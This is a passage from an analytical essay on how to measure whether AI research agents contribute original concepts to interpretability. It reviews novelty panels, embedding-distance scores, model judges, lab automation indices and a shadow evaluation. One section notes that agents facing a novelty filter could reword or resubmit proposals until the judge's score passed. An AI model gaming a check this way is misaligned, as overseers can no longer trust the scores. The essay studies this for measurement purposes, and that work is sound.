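Researchers would find it hard to decide where the forget-closure should end. For induction heads, it would include the original papers, tutorials and code, and probably any description of a head that attends to the previous word. If they remove too little, the model can piece the idea together from what remains, but if they remove too much, it loses things that the original discoverers knew. Yang interprets failure as a sign that the model depends on stored fragments, but the unlearning might have damaged its ability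 to reason about attention at all. Checking its scores on unrelated subjects, as Yang recommends, would not reveal this damage. A better control would be to test the model on a similar problem about attention whose answer lies outside the closure.

### From a paper's puzzle to its hypothesis

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested unmodified models and withheld the answer from the prompt. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, all posted after 2023. For each preprint, o3-mini extracted the hypothesis, the puzzle it addressed and some factual context. Then 26 models, including o3-mini, proposed hypotheses from the context and puzzle alone. Each paper's author rated five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the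 idea. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Average ratings were around the middle of the scale. Models without step-by-step reasoning tended to propose similar ideas, while reasoning models proposed more varied ones. People rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or difference, and every model proposed them even less often.

These ratings measure how good an idea seemed to the author, not how often a model reached the author's own hypothesis. Remembering that hypothesis from the author's paper could even raise a model's ratings, because authors were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own and considered them more likely to be true, though less novel.

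Among other precautions, Bao and colleagues discarded a puzzle or its context if any sentence was too similar to the hypothesis. Their similarity threshold caught 95% of deliberate paraphrases, but it might miss a hypothesis spread over two sentences. Two of the models could also search the web, where the original preprints were available.

The researchers searched a sample of Dolma, an open training corpus, for text from 8,000 of the papers to check whether models had trained on them. They found four apparent matches, all false alarms. This is weak evidence that the models hadn't seen the papers, because the papers were from 2024 and that version of Dolma came out in January 2024, before most of them existed, while some of the 26 models trained on later text.

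Even a perfect filter would not prevent a model from recalling the hypothesis from older work. The study's own example is the puzzle of why people repay loans more reliably when a group shares responsibility for them. The human hypothesis is that members monitor and pressure one another, which economists have discussed since at least 1990. The context also mentions that everyone is responsible if one member defaults, which makes the hypothesis easy to guess.

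### A test with a new interpretability concept

None of these studies shows whether a model can come up with an interpretability concept it has never encountered. Haklay and colleagues used circuits that were already published, Uzunoglu and colleagues tested materials and DNA, not interpretability, and Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, where most machine-learning preprints appear.

A suitable test would use about ten concepts first published after the agent's training cutoff, chosen before any runs. For each concept, the agent would receive a puzzle, the literature up to its cutoff, the network that the original researchers studied, and the tools they had. It would have no web access, a fixed number of experiments and one final answer. A second group of runs would get the puzzle and literature but no experiments, to measure how often the agent could guess the concept. If 12 of 20 runs reached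 the concept with experiments and 11 of 20 without them, the puzzle made the concept too easy to guess.

The researchers would write down beforehand what an answer must contain. For induction heads, an answer would have to describe what each of the two heads does and how the second depends on the first. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which group they came from. The agent's concept would also have to predict the behaviour of a second network that the agent had not examined. If an explanation differs from the published one but passes this check, graders should record it separately rather than as a failure, since the published one may be incomplete.

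Writing the puzzle is the hardest part. The table uses induction heads again to show how much of an idea a question can supply.

| Puzzle | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|
| What changes inside a small language model as it trains? | Little more than a topic |
| Why does the model predict words late in a text better than early ones? | An observation that needs explaining |
| How does the model continue a phrase that has appeared once before? | A specific behaviour, already separated from the rest |
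| Which heads find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it? | The mechanism, so that only the search remains |

The first question is too open to grade, because an agent could give a good answer that has nothing to do with induction heads. The last resembles SAEScientist-Bench, where people supply the concept and the agent looks for a match. The more a question specifies what to explain, the easier it is to grade, but deciding what to explain was part of the original discovery. An agent given any puzzle also knows that there is something to find, which the original researchers did not know. Testing the agent on the same concept with two or three of these wordings would show how much help it needs.

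Some of the puzzles should therefore have no special mechanism behind them. An agent that always proposes a mechanism would get these wrong, and the shortage of null hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' results suggests that this could happen often.

The person who writes a puzzle usually knows the answer and tends to leave out facts that turned out not to matter. Laboratories could avoid this by depositing their questions, with the data they have so far, before they solve them. But many would stay unsolved for years, and an agent with a suitable cutoff might be out of date by the time there were enough answers to grade it.

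## Judging whether an idea is new and useful

Researchers can withhold a published concept from an agent and grade its answer against the original, but they have no original to grade against when an agent proposes a concept that nobody has published. A literature search can show that an idea is old, but it doesn't measure how much a new idea differs from earlier work or whether the difference is useful. Researchers use three kinds of rating to judge both.

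| Rating | What it measures | What can raise the score of a poor idea |
|---|---|---|
| Blind panel of experts | How unfamiliar and promising the idea seems to people in the field | A new name for an old method; an untested promise |
| Distance from earlier papers | How much the idea's text differs from published texts | Unusual wording; an arbitrary mixture of topics |
| Language model as judge | How the idea compares with what the model knows or finds | A source the model misses; a proposal written to please the judge |

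### What a panel of experts saw in AI ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them.

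The human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the agent's ideas averaged 5.64. The agent's ideas that Si chose by hand averaged 5.81. The difference in novelty remained statistically significant when the researchers averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The study compared fairly ordinary human ideas with agent ideas selected from a large pool. The 49 human authors placed their idea, on average, in the top 43% of those they had worked on, and 37 of them thought of it on the spot. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted those it ranked highest. Its proposals were also about 30% longer, which may have made them seem more developed.

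The reviewers barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and, using only the top and bottom quarters of the ranking, checked whether both groups placed the idea in the same half. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 71.9% for full papers about language models at a major conference. An average over 49 ideas can still be informative, but ratings from two or three experts are weak evidence about a single idea. A laboratory that asks three colleagues whether its agent's hypothesis is novel can expect a different answer from another three.

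### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up study, tested how good the ideas were by having researchers carry them out. It randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the first study. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the agent, and the researchers didn't know the source of theirs. They spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results, also without knowing the source of each idea.

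| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and ended up lower on each. With only 43 projects, the remaining differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore strong evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

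The changes people made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the fall. In six of the AI projects, the researcher replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, and a reviewer of at least one resulting paper complained about this. Removing all six projects did not change the conclusions.

Reviewers had different evidence in the two studies. A reviewer of a proposal often has to assume that the method will work, while a reviewer of a finished paper can see whether it did and may also notice missing comparisons or that the method needs a lot of computing power. This could explain why the scores for excitement and effectiveness fell.

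The fall in the novelty score is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't change what had already been published. Disappointing results may have lowered every score, including novelty. In the second study, the overall score was closely correlated with all the others. But the human ideas' overall score also fell, by 0.63 points, and their novelty score hardly changed.

Another possibility is that the first novelty score partly measured unfamiliarity. One of the agent's ideas was called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", a name that would have sounded unfamiliar to reviewers. After someone built it, a reviewer complained that it worked little better than a basic prompt for empathy. Experiments make an idea concrete and let reviewers compare it with the simplest alternative, so they can more easily see how it resembles known methods.

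An idea can be unfamiliar because nobody has thought of it, because the reader missed an earlier version, or because people who considered it saw no reason to try it. It is hard for a reviewer to tell which from a short proposal. Language models can produce many unfamiliar combinations of techniques, so they could score well for novelty without much insight. This explanation fits the earlier finding that two of this agent's four public proposals had close predecessors in the literature.

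Si and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. A panel could test it by including some proposals that combine two randomly chosen techniques. If reviewers rated these as more novel than researchers' own ideas, the ratings would mostly measure unfamiliarity.

All these ideas were about prompting, and the agent used a 2024 model. Newer models may produce ideas that hold up better. Interpretability ideas could also fare differently, since a proposal about a model's internal workings includes a factual claim as well as a technique, and the claim can be false even if the technique runs perfectly.

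### Measuring distance from earlier papers

Software can compare an idea with far more papers than any reviewer could read. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The simplest novelty score is the idea's average distance from the five closest earlier abstracts.

Wang, Cui and colleagues tested this score in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025), using papers that they had classified as novel or not novel. A randomly chosen novel paper scored higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one 86% of the time in machine learning and 70% of the time in medicine. When the researchers compared novel medical papers with non-novel machine-learning papers, the figure fell to 36%, worse than chance. Papers are packed more closely in some fields than in others, so a routine paper in a sparse field can be further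 from its neighbours than an original paper in a crowded one.

Wang and colleagues therefore compare each idea with its own neighbourhood. They calculate

ND = (1/50) × Σ *d*(**v**, **v**ₖ)

where **v** is the position of the idea, **v**ₖ are the positions of the 50 nearest papers, and *d* is the distance between two positions. They make the same calculation for each of the 100 papers nearest to the idea. The novelty score is the percentage of those papers whose ND is no larger than the idea's. If the idea's ND is 0.30 and 80 of its neighbours have an ND of 0.30 or less, it scores 80. With this method, the figure for the mixed fields rose from 36% to 80%.

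The labels in this test are doubtful, however. The "novel" papers were recent ones from a leading conference or journal, and the "non-novel" papers were older and highly cited. An influential paper has many close neighbours because other researchers followed it, so the score may reflect influence or age rather than novelty. The original paper on induction heads would probably look unoriginal today, and a recent idea could look highly original because researchers had good reason not to pursue it.

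Embeddings also reflect subject and wording more than mechanism. The claim that a head copies names is the opposite of the claim that it suppresses them, but the embeddings of the two claims would probably be close together. If an agent described a standard probe in the vocabulary of optics, the embedding of its description might be far from those of all interpretability papers. Rewriting each idea as a plain description of its mechanism before measuring the distance would reduce the problem with unusual vocabulary, but not the problem with opposite claims.

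### How far AI ideas travel

Distances are more useful for comparing large collections of ideas than for grading one. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five AI systems to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from lithium-ion batteries to pancreatic cancer. For each idea, a system received five related papers and was told to propose a novel research question and method. Four of the systems could also search for other papers that were available when the original five came out.

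The AI ideas were more similar to one another than the human papers were. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5%. The AI ideas were also closer to the five papers they started from. Their average distance from the centre of those papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for human papers that later cited at least one of the five. The 95% interval for this difference was 0.083 to 0.092.

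With so many ideas, chance can't plausibly explain either gap, but the comparison may exaggerate both. A human paper might cite one of the five only for a dataset or a statistical test and otherwise be about something else, while the AI systems had to build on all five. Models that follow the same template may also use similar wording, which would bring their ideas closer in the embedding space. As a partial check on this, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, still below the human figure.

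Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea into a question and one or more methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% included a method that was absent. This fits the pattern in interpretability benchmarks, where people supply the question and agents supply hypotheses and sometimes methods. But many of the new methods could be well known elsewhere, since they only had to be absent from five papers. Giving a system five papers on one topic also makes it more likely to keep their question.

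The study's estimate of impact is weaker. Citation scores averaged 0.387 for the human papers closest to the AI ideas and 0.492 for the human follow-on papers. These are not quite the same measure, because an AI idea is scored by its neighbours' citations and a follow-on paper by its own. When the researchers tested the neighbour method on human papers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' actual citations.

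Four of the five language models (Llama 3.1, Hermes 4, Gemma 4 and Qwen3) were open-weight, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth was GPT-5.4. Its ideas were the most concentrated, and their distance from the starting papers fell furthest below that of human ideas (0.289 against 0.411). The more capable model therefore did not explore more widely, although the estimated impact of its ideas was about the same as that of human work. The study did not test any Claude model or anything newer than GPT-5.4, and none of its agents ran experiments. An agent that sees an unexpected result may move further from the literature than one that only reads it.

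### Agents that had to surprise a judge

A novelty requirement can change what agents propose. In the August 2026 study of alignment failures, Chen and colleagues repeated the search for two failures, sycophancy and power seeking, but this time they let an AAR train a model only if a judge scored its proposed method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5 with web search.

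Surprise measures whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably think of the method. A score of 1–20 means the field's default, 41–60 a sensible but not immediately obvious adaptation, and 81–100 a mechanism that a literature search doesn't turn up. Chen and colleagues also measured dissimilarity, the method's distance from published techniques. They kept the two scores separate because a method can be unlike anything published and still be obvious. They told judges to look for earlier work that undercut the idea and to ignore complexity and whether the method works.

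| Best method | Surprise, sycophancy | Surprise, power seeking | Dissimilarity, sycophancy | Dissimilarity, power seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proposal | 36 | 41 | 34 | 41 |
| AAR, no novelty rule | 39 | 42 | 47 | 47 |
| AAR, with novelty rule | 64 | 66 | 57 | 69 |

The surprise scores of 64 and 66 are less impressive than they look, because the rule blocked anything at 60 or below. An agent whose proposal failed could try again any number of times, so it could change the idea, change the description or just resubmit until a score was high enough. The rise in dissimilarity is better evidence that the methods changed, since the rule did not require it, though language models still produced that measurement.

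The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. On sycophancy, the best one closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% in the run without the rule. On power seeking, both closed 41%. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents conversations designed to provoke the failure and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The novel method was far safer on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary method and barely better than no training.

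There was only one run per failure, so luck could explain either audit result. The runs do show that an agent can produce proposals beyond its usual ones. The judge's score did not reliably indicate which unusual method would work outside the benchmarks, which is unsurprising because the judge was instructed to ignore effectiveness.

Without the novelty rule, the agents' ideas did not generally score higher than people's in the judges' ratings. Across seven failures, 30 human ideas averaged 42 for surprise, compared with 33 for a matched random sample of 30 AAR methods and 36 for the seven winning methods. Each average pools six judgments per idea, two from each of three Claude models.

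### What a model judge's score is worth

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compared model judges with human reviewers on a much larger set of ideas. It used 1,381 submissions to a machine-learning conference that reviewers had given similar novelty scores, and converted those scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model summarised each paper's idea. The model judges received the summary and the abstracts of related work, then gave a grade and a reason.

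The main score, macro-F1, measures how accurately a judge uses each of the five grades, counting all grades equally. The best of seven models, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100. Picking grades at random would score about 18.5, given the mix of grades among the 277 test ideas. GPT-5's grades were off by an average of 0.93 points, while giving every idea a 3 would produce an average error of 0.86. None of the models correctly identified any of the ideas that reviewers had considered not novel.

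The models' reasons were much better than their grades. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. A model might therefore list the right earlier methods, explain how the idea overlaps with them, and still grade it "somewhat novel". For someone tracing an idea, the list of overlaps is worth checking, but the grade is best ignored.

Newer models had the same problem. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six, including Claude Opus 4.5 (17.1), Gemini 3 Pro (15.3) and GPT-5.4 (15.1). The models mostly gave grades of 3 or 4. The paper then used an interpretability method to get better judgments. It had an open model reason about an idea, then trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of that reasoning to predict the reviewers' grade.

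The best probe, on Gemma 3 27B, scored 25.2, which is still poor. Across nine models, the probes improved on the best alternative method by an average of 22%. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models' beliefs about novelty are more accurate than their stated grades. The probe might instead have learned from its 1,104 training examples what these reviewers tended to reward. Fine-tuning the models on the same kind of data worked less well, which slightly favours the researchers' interpretation.

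The benchmark may be somewhat unfair to the models. The reviewers read full papers and based part of their score on the novelty and significance of the results, which a short summary of the idea may leave out. The reviewers' grades are also opinions, so a model could be right when it disagrees with them. Neither problem explains why the models almost never use the lowest grade.

In the 2024 panel study, the best model judge agreed with the reviewers' ranking 53.3% of the time. That is close to the 56.1% agreement among the reviewers, but both figures are so near chance that the similarity is only weak evidence for the judge. Model judges may also focus on the wrong things. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that, compared with expert reviews, model-written reviews emphasise technical validity too much and novelty too little.

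Giving a judge earlier papers for comparison can help. In Wang and colleagues' test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet distinguished novel from non-novel machine-learning papers 81% of the time when it had ten related papers, and 55% of the time when it had only the conference's review guidelines. On medical papers, it was right only 62% of the time, even with related papers.

These benchmarks did not test Claude Sonnet 5 or the surprise scale, so they don't show what a score of 64 means. Claude Sonnet 5 could search the web and had detailed instructions, and it may be considerably better than the judges that were tested. Researchers could check by giving it published interpretability methods under invented names, such as the refusal direction described as "compliance-axis displacement", and random combinations of known techniques. If many of either kind scored above 60, an agent could pass the filter without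 having a new idea.

### A later check for interpretability concepts

The worth of an interpretability concept shows in what other researchers can do with it. Chen and colleagues' agents later used the refusal direction in jailbreak defences. That use is better evidence of its value than a novelty score would have been in 2024, when a reviewer could have objected that it came from a familiar technique.

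The team should therefore treat early ratings as forecasts to check later. It records each score with its date and the exact description the raters saw. It also keeps the ideas that scored low, because otherwise nobody could discover that the raters had been rejecting the best ones.

One check could follow the design of the 2025 study and take a few weeks. Suppose a laboratory has 20 AI-originated concepts and 20 human ones with similar early scores. It rewrites them in the same format and gives each to a researcher who doesn't know its source. The researcher has a fixed budget to predict something about a network the proposer never examined, such as which prompts will make a probe fail. A second researcher makes the same predictions using only established concepts. The new concept passes if it leads to more accurate predictions. Experts can then rate its novelty again after seeing the results.

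Twenty concepts per group is about the minimum. If ratings vary between ideas as much as they did in the 2024 panel, with a standard deviation of around 1.3 points, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would be about ±0.8, roughly the size of the novelty gap the panel found. A small laboratory might test more concepts by using agents as the testers, provided the agents had not seen the concepts before.

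A slower check would be to see, after one or two years, whether later work depends on the concept, meaning that it would fail or do worse without it. If a jailbreak defence edits the refusal direction, for example, researchers can run the defence without the edit and see whether it still works as well. Citations are a poor measure of dependence because a paper can cite a concept without needing it. Researchers should compare each AI-originated concept with human concepts published at about the same time, since people have had longer to adopt older concepts.

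Agents make it easier to inflate such a count. A company could have its agents write hundreds of papers that use a concept its own model proposed, or put the concept in the literature survey that every agent reads. Counting independent research groups would be more accurate than counting papers. Widespread use can also reinforce a mistake, as with the published labels for attention heads that later measurements contradicted. At least one group should therefore try to replicate the original finding on a different model.

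Lack of use is weaker evidence, because agents can write far more papers than researchers will read and a useful concept could go unnoticed. Running the shorter check on a random sample of ignored proposals would estimate how many good ones the count of later uses missed.

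## Measuring the AI share of conceptual work over time

Checking individual ideas can't confirm that AI systems now supply more of interpretability's ideas than they used to. That requires judging many projects across the field in the same way, year after year. AI companies have begun to publish figures that resemble such a measurement, but most of these cover tasks, code or computing rather than ideas.

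### From single judgments to a series

A team tracking the AI share over time has to decide which work to include before looking at any results. It might list the conferences, forums and code repositories where interpretability work appears, then randomly sample everything posted there each year. If it instead collected papers that mention AI agents, the measured AI share would be high from the start and would rise whenever mentioning agents became fashionable.

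Papers are easier to sample than projects, but a sample of papers is biased because failed projects rarely become papers and one automated pipeline can produce hundreds of papers. The team can reduce both problems by sampling research groups, then taking a fixed number of projects from each, including abandoned ones. The groups would have to agree to this in advance and keep provenance records as they work.

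Raters divide each project into parts such as the question, the concept and each hypothesis. They assign every part to a person, an AI system, both jointly, the existing literature or "unknown". They work from logs with names and, where possible, dates hidden, because a rater who expects AI's share to grow may see growth that isn't there. The "unknown" category is important because records will probably improve over time, and if the team dropped unclear cases, better records alone could change the measured trend.

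Two raters should code each project independently so that the team can report how often they agree. A raw percentage is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose each rater assigns 90% of concepts to people and 10% to AI. They would agree on 82% of concepts by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the agreement observed and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the raters agree on 88% of concepts, κ is only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

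Mistakes also push a small share upwards. Imagine that AI systems really originate 2% of concepts, and that raters recognise 90% of these but wrongly credit AI with 5% of the concepts that came from people. They would report an AI share of 6.7% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05), and nearly three-quarters of the concepts they credited to AI would be errors. To measure its error rates, the team can mix in projects whose history it already knows. It can then correct the reported share:

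(0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 2%

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team codes 100 interpretability projects in each of two years and finds 1,000 parts each time. The last two columns give the hours a skilled person would need for each part and the points an expert panel gave it for importance.

| Part | Number each year | Supplied by AI, year 1 | Supplied by AI, year 2 | Hours each | Points each |
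|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Concepts | 40 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 |
| Hypotheses | 200 | 20 | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| Methods | 160 | 16 | 36 | 15 | 2 |
| Experiments | 300 | 150 | 270 | 40 | 1 |
| Interpretations | 200 | 60 | 140 | 10 | 1 |

AI's share of all the parts doubles from 25% to 50%, while its share of concepts stays at 5%. One could truthfully report that AI now does half of interpretability research, but that figure doesn't show who supplies the concepts. It also depends heavily on how the team weights the parts.

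| Weighting | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each part counts equally | 25% | 50% |
| Hours a person would need | 36% | 68% |
| Importance points | 11% | 20% |
| Concepts only | 5% | 5% |

Weighting by hours gives more credit to whoever runs the experiments, because experiments take longest. With weighting by importance, the result depends on the expert panel's scores. If the panel had given a concept 100 points rather than 25, the year-2 figure would be 13%.

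The hours a person would need for the work are a better measure of AI's contribution than the hours actually worked, because the measure shouldn't fall when the AI system gets faster. If the agents work ten times faster than people, AI accounts for only about 18% of the hours actually worked in year 2, even though it did the same work.

A simple count has the opposite weakness, since it rises with the volume of work. If agents ran another 1,000 experiments in year 3 and nothing else changed, AI's share of the parts would rise from 50% to 75%. Statisticians who measure inflation handle a similar problem by pricing a fixed basket of goods. If the team kept each part's weight at its year-1 level, the year-3 figure would be 52%.

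The flat concept share isn't visible in any of the overall figures, so the team should publish a share for each part. The concept share is the least certain of these. With two AI-originated concepts out of 40, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%, so the true share could have tripled between the two years without the team noticing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, the team would need about 435 concepts a year, or nearly 1,100 projects. It could reduce the coding work by having raters skim a large sample for possible new concepts and fully code only the projects that have them.

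### What Anthropic means by "leads"

The most prominent existing series is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes it as one of three measurements, alongside the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

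*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the results. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of the task from a "high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, people have little or no involvement. Raj reports that over 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or above in August, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

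In ordinary English, leading a research project usually includes deciding what it is about, but work can be rated a 4 on Epoch AI's scale even when a person requested it. For example, if a researcher tells Claude to find out whether a feature tracks deception, and Claude does most of the work, the researcher has still supplied the question and the hypothesis. The rating would be the same if Claude also came up with a new concept. The index therefore shows how much of the work Claude carries out, but is weak evidence about how many of the ideas are Claude's.

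The headline figure also makes the speed of the rise easy to misread, because it counts only work that has passed a threshold. If automation is a matter of degree and pieces of work are spread in a bell curve around the average, the August figures would fit an average level of about 3.7. With the same spread, a share below 1% in February would imply an average of about 2.8 or less. The more than 26-fold increase in the share that Claude leads would then correspond to a rise of roughly one level in the average, which is a big change in six months but much less dramatic than the increase in share.

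Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model can rate far more work than a panel of people, but it may share blind spots with the agents it is rating. If the company used a newer model or different instructions for the later ratings, that change could account for some of the increase. The best check would be to have one model re-rate a random sample of work from both months and have people outside the company rate the same sample.

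A breakdown by stage of research would show more about AI's share of the ideas. Epoch AI groups its tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The 26% would mean something very different if Claude led 70% of building and 2% of deciding than if it led 26% of every phase. The design phase would need a further split, because it covers both research ideas and engineering specifications. Epoch AI has already divided some of the tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

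Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and warns that AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A list based on how people work today would omit those ways, so an interpretability series should include a category for contributions that don't fit its existing parts.

### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the claim, as OpenAI defines it, is about execution.

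OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This suggests that agents needed a lot of help, but a count of interventions doesn't show what kind. A researcher might have approved a request for more computing power, corrected a file path or supplied the hypothesis that made the project work. If OpenAI sorted a random sample of interventions into permissions, corrections, directions and specific ideas, readers could learn much more about where the ideas came from.

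High-level planning is a minimal fraction of the text OpenAI's agents produce, when that text is sorted into Epoch AI's phases. This fraction doesn't show how much of the planning people do, because planning takes few words. A decision to abandon an approach might take 50 tokens, while the code to test its replacement takes 50,000. At that ratio, planning would be only about 0.1% of the agents' output even if they made every such decision.

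To find AI's share of the planning, OpenAI would also have to count the decisions people make, including those in meetings. Its statement that people judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence than the token figure, although it is a general description and not a measurement.

OpenAI's comparison of human and agent labour is an example of weighting by time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about 76% of the total. Before June, they had accounted for less than half. These shares don't show how many of the ideas came from agents.

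### Shares of code

AI's share of code is easier to measure than its share of ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. These figures measure only execution, so if a researcher thinks of an experiment and Claude writes the program, all of the code counts as Claude's. In interpretability, the code that implements the idea can also be a small part of the program. Switching off an attention head may take a few lines, while loading the model, preparing the texts and plotting the results take hundreds.

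Code volume has a similar limit as a measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and concise as the old, his economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

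Even if Kwa is right, higher output doesn't mean that more of the ideas come from AI. A researcher who uses an agent to test twice as many of her own hypotheses has doubled her output, and AI's share of the hypotheses is still zero.

### Ratings from the people who did the work

Nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1*, a project that trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, rated how autonomously AI agents had worked on different parts of it. They rated experimentation at level 4, and architecture and algorithm design at level 2. They also rated monitoring and deployment higher than design, which they found still depended more on human judgment and direction. A breakdown like this is more useful than a single figure for the whole project because it shows where humans contributed most.

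We would expect this pattern if AI mostly carries out research, but the ratings measure autonomy, so they don't show who had the ideas at either level. The nine contributors had also helped create the workflow they were rating, and they rated it only once.

Repeating the survey on the next model would produce a short series of measurements. However, people get used to new tools, and an agent that seemed independent this year may seem ordinary in two years. The contributors could rate some of the old logs again alongside the new ones to show any change in their standards.

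### An outside check on two unpublished papers

The best independent evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a "shadow evaluation" in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two human-written papers. Those papers' authors gave the agents a 2 and a 1 out of 6. Neither paper was public at the time, so the agents can't have seen the answers in training or found them online.

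Both questions are close to interpretability. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well researchers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was meant for, and the agent looked for signals in the model's internals. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credit and full web access.

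The agents completed all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing GPU servers and assembled finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 11 of the researchers' collaborators predicted how the engineering would go, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

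The agents had enough hypotheses, but their papers still failed. The reviewers noted that the agents' candidate hypotheses were similar to the reviewers' own initial approaches. The agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and abandoned them after weak results. They started with their most ambitious ideas, so giving up too early left them with their least interesting ones.

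The agent working on personas budgeted 42 hours for exploration and planned to evaluate three methods. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal from inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

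AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't redesign the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

If we credit each part of the work separately, the agents supplied hypotheses, code and experiments, but failed at choosing evidence that could settle the question, interpreting weak results and deciding when to change direction. The detailed scores support this finding, which is more precise than "AI has no ideas". The paper on personas got 3 out of 4 for originality despite its low overall score. The reviewers were interested in its minor finding that training a model narrowly on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

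The agents' hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, perhaps because agents are now good at generating the ideas an expert would try first, or perhaps because the questions made those ideas easy to guess. An agent given only a topic might have done worse.

Two weaknesses of the study are its small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI system had written what they were grading. Repeating the study on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so no single model or piece of software was the sole cause. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to lock onto an early conclusion.

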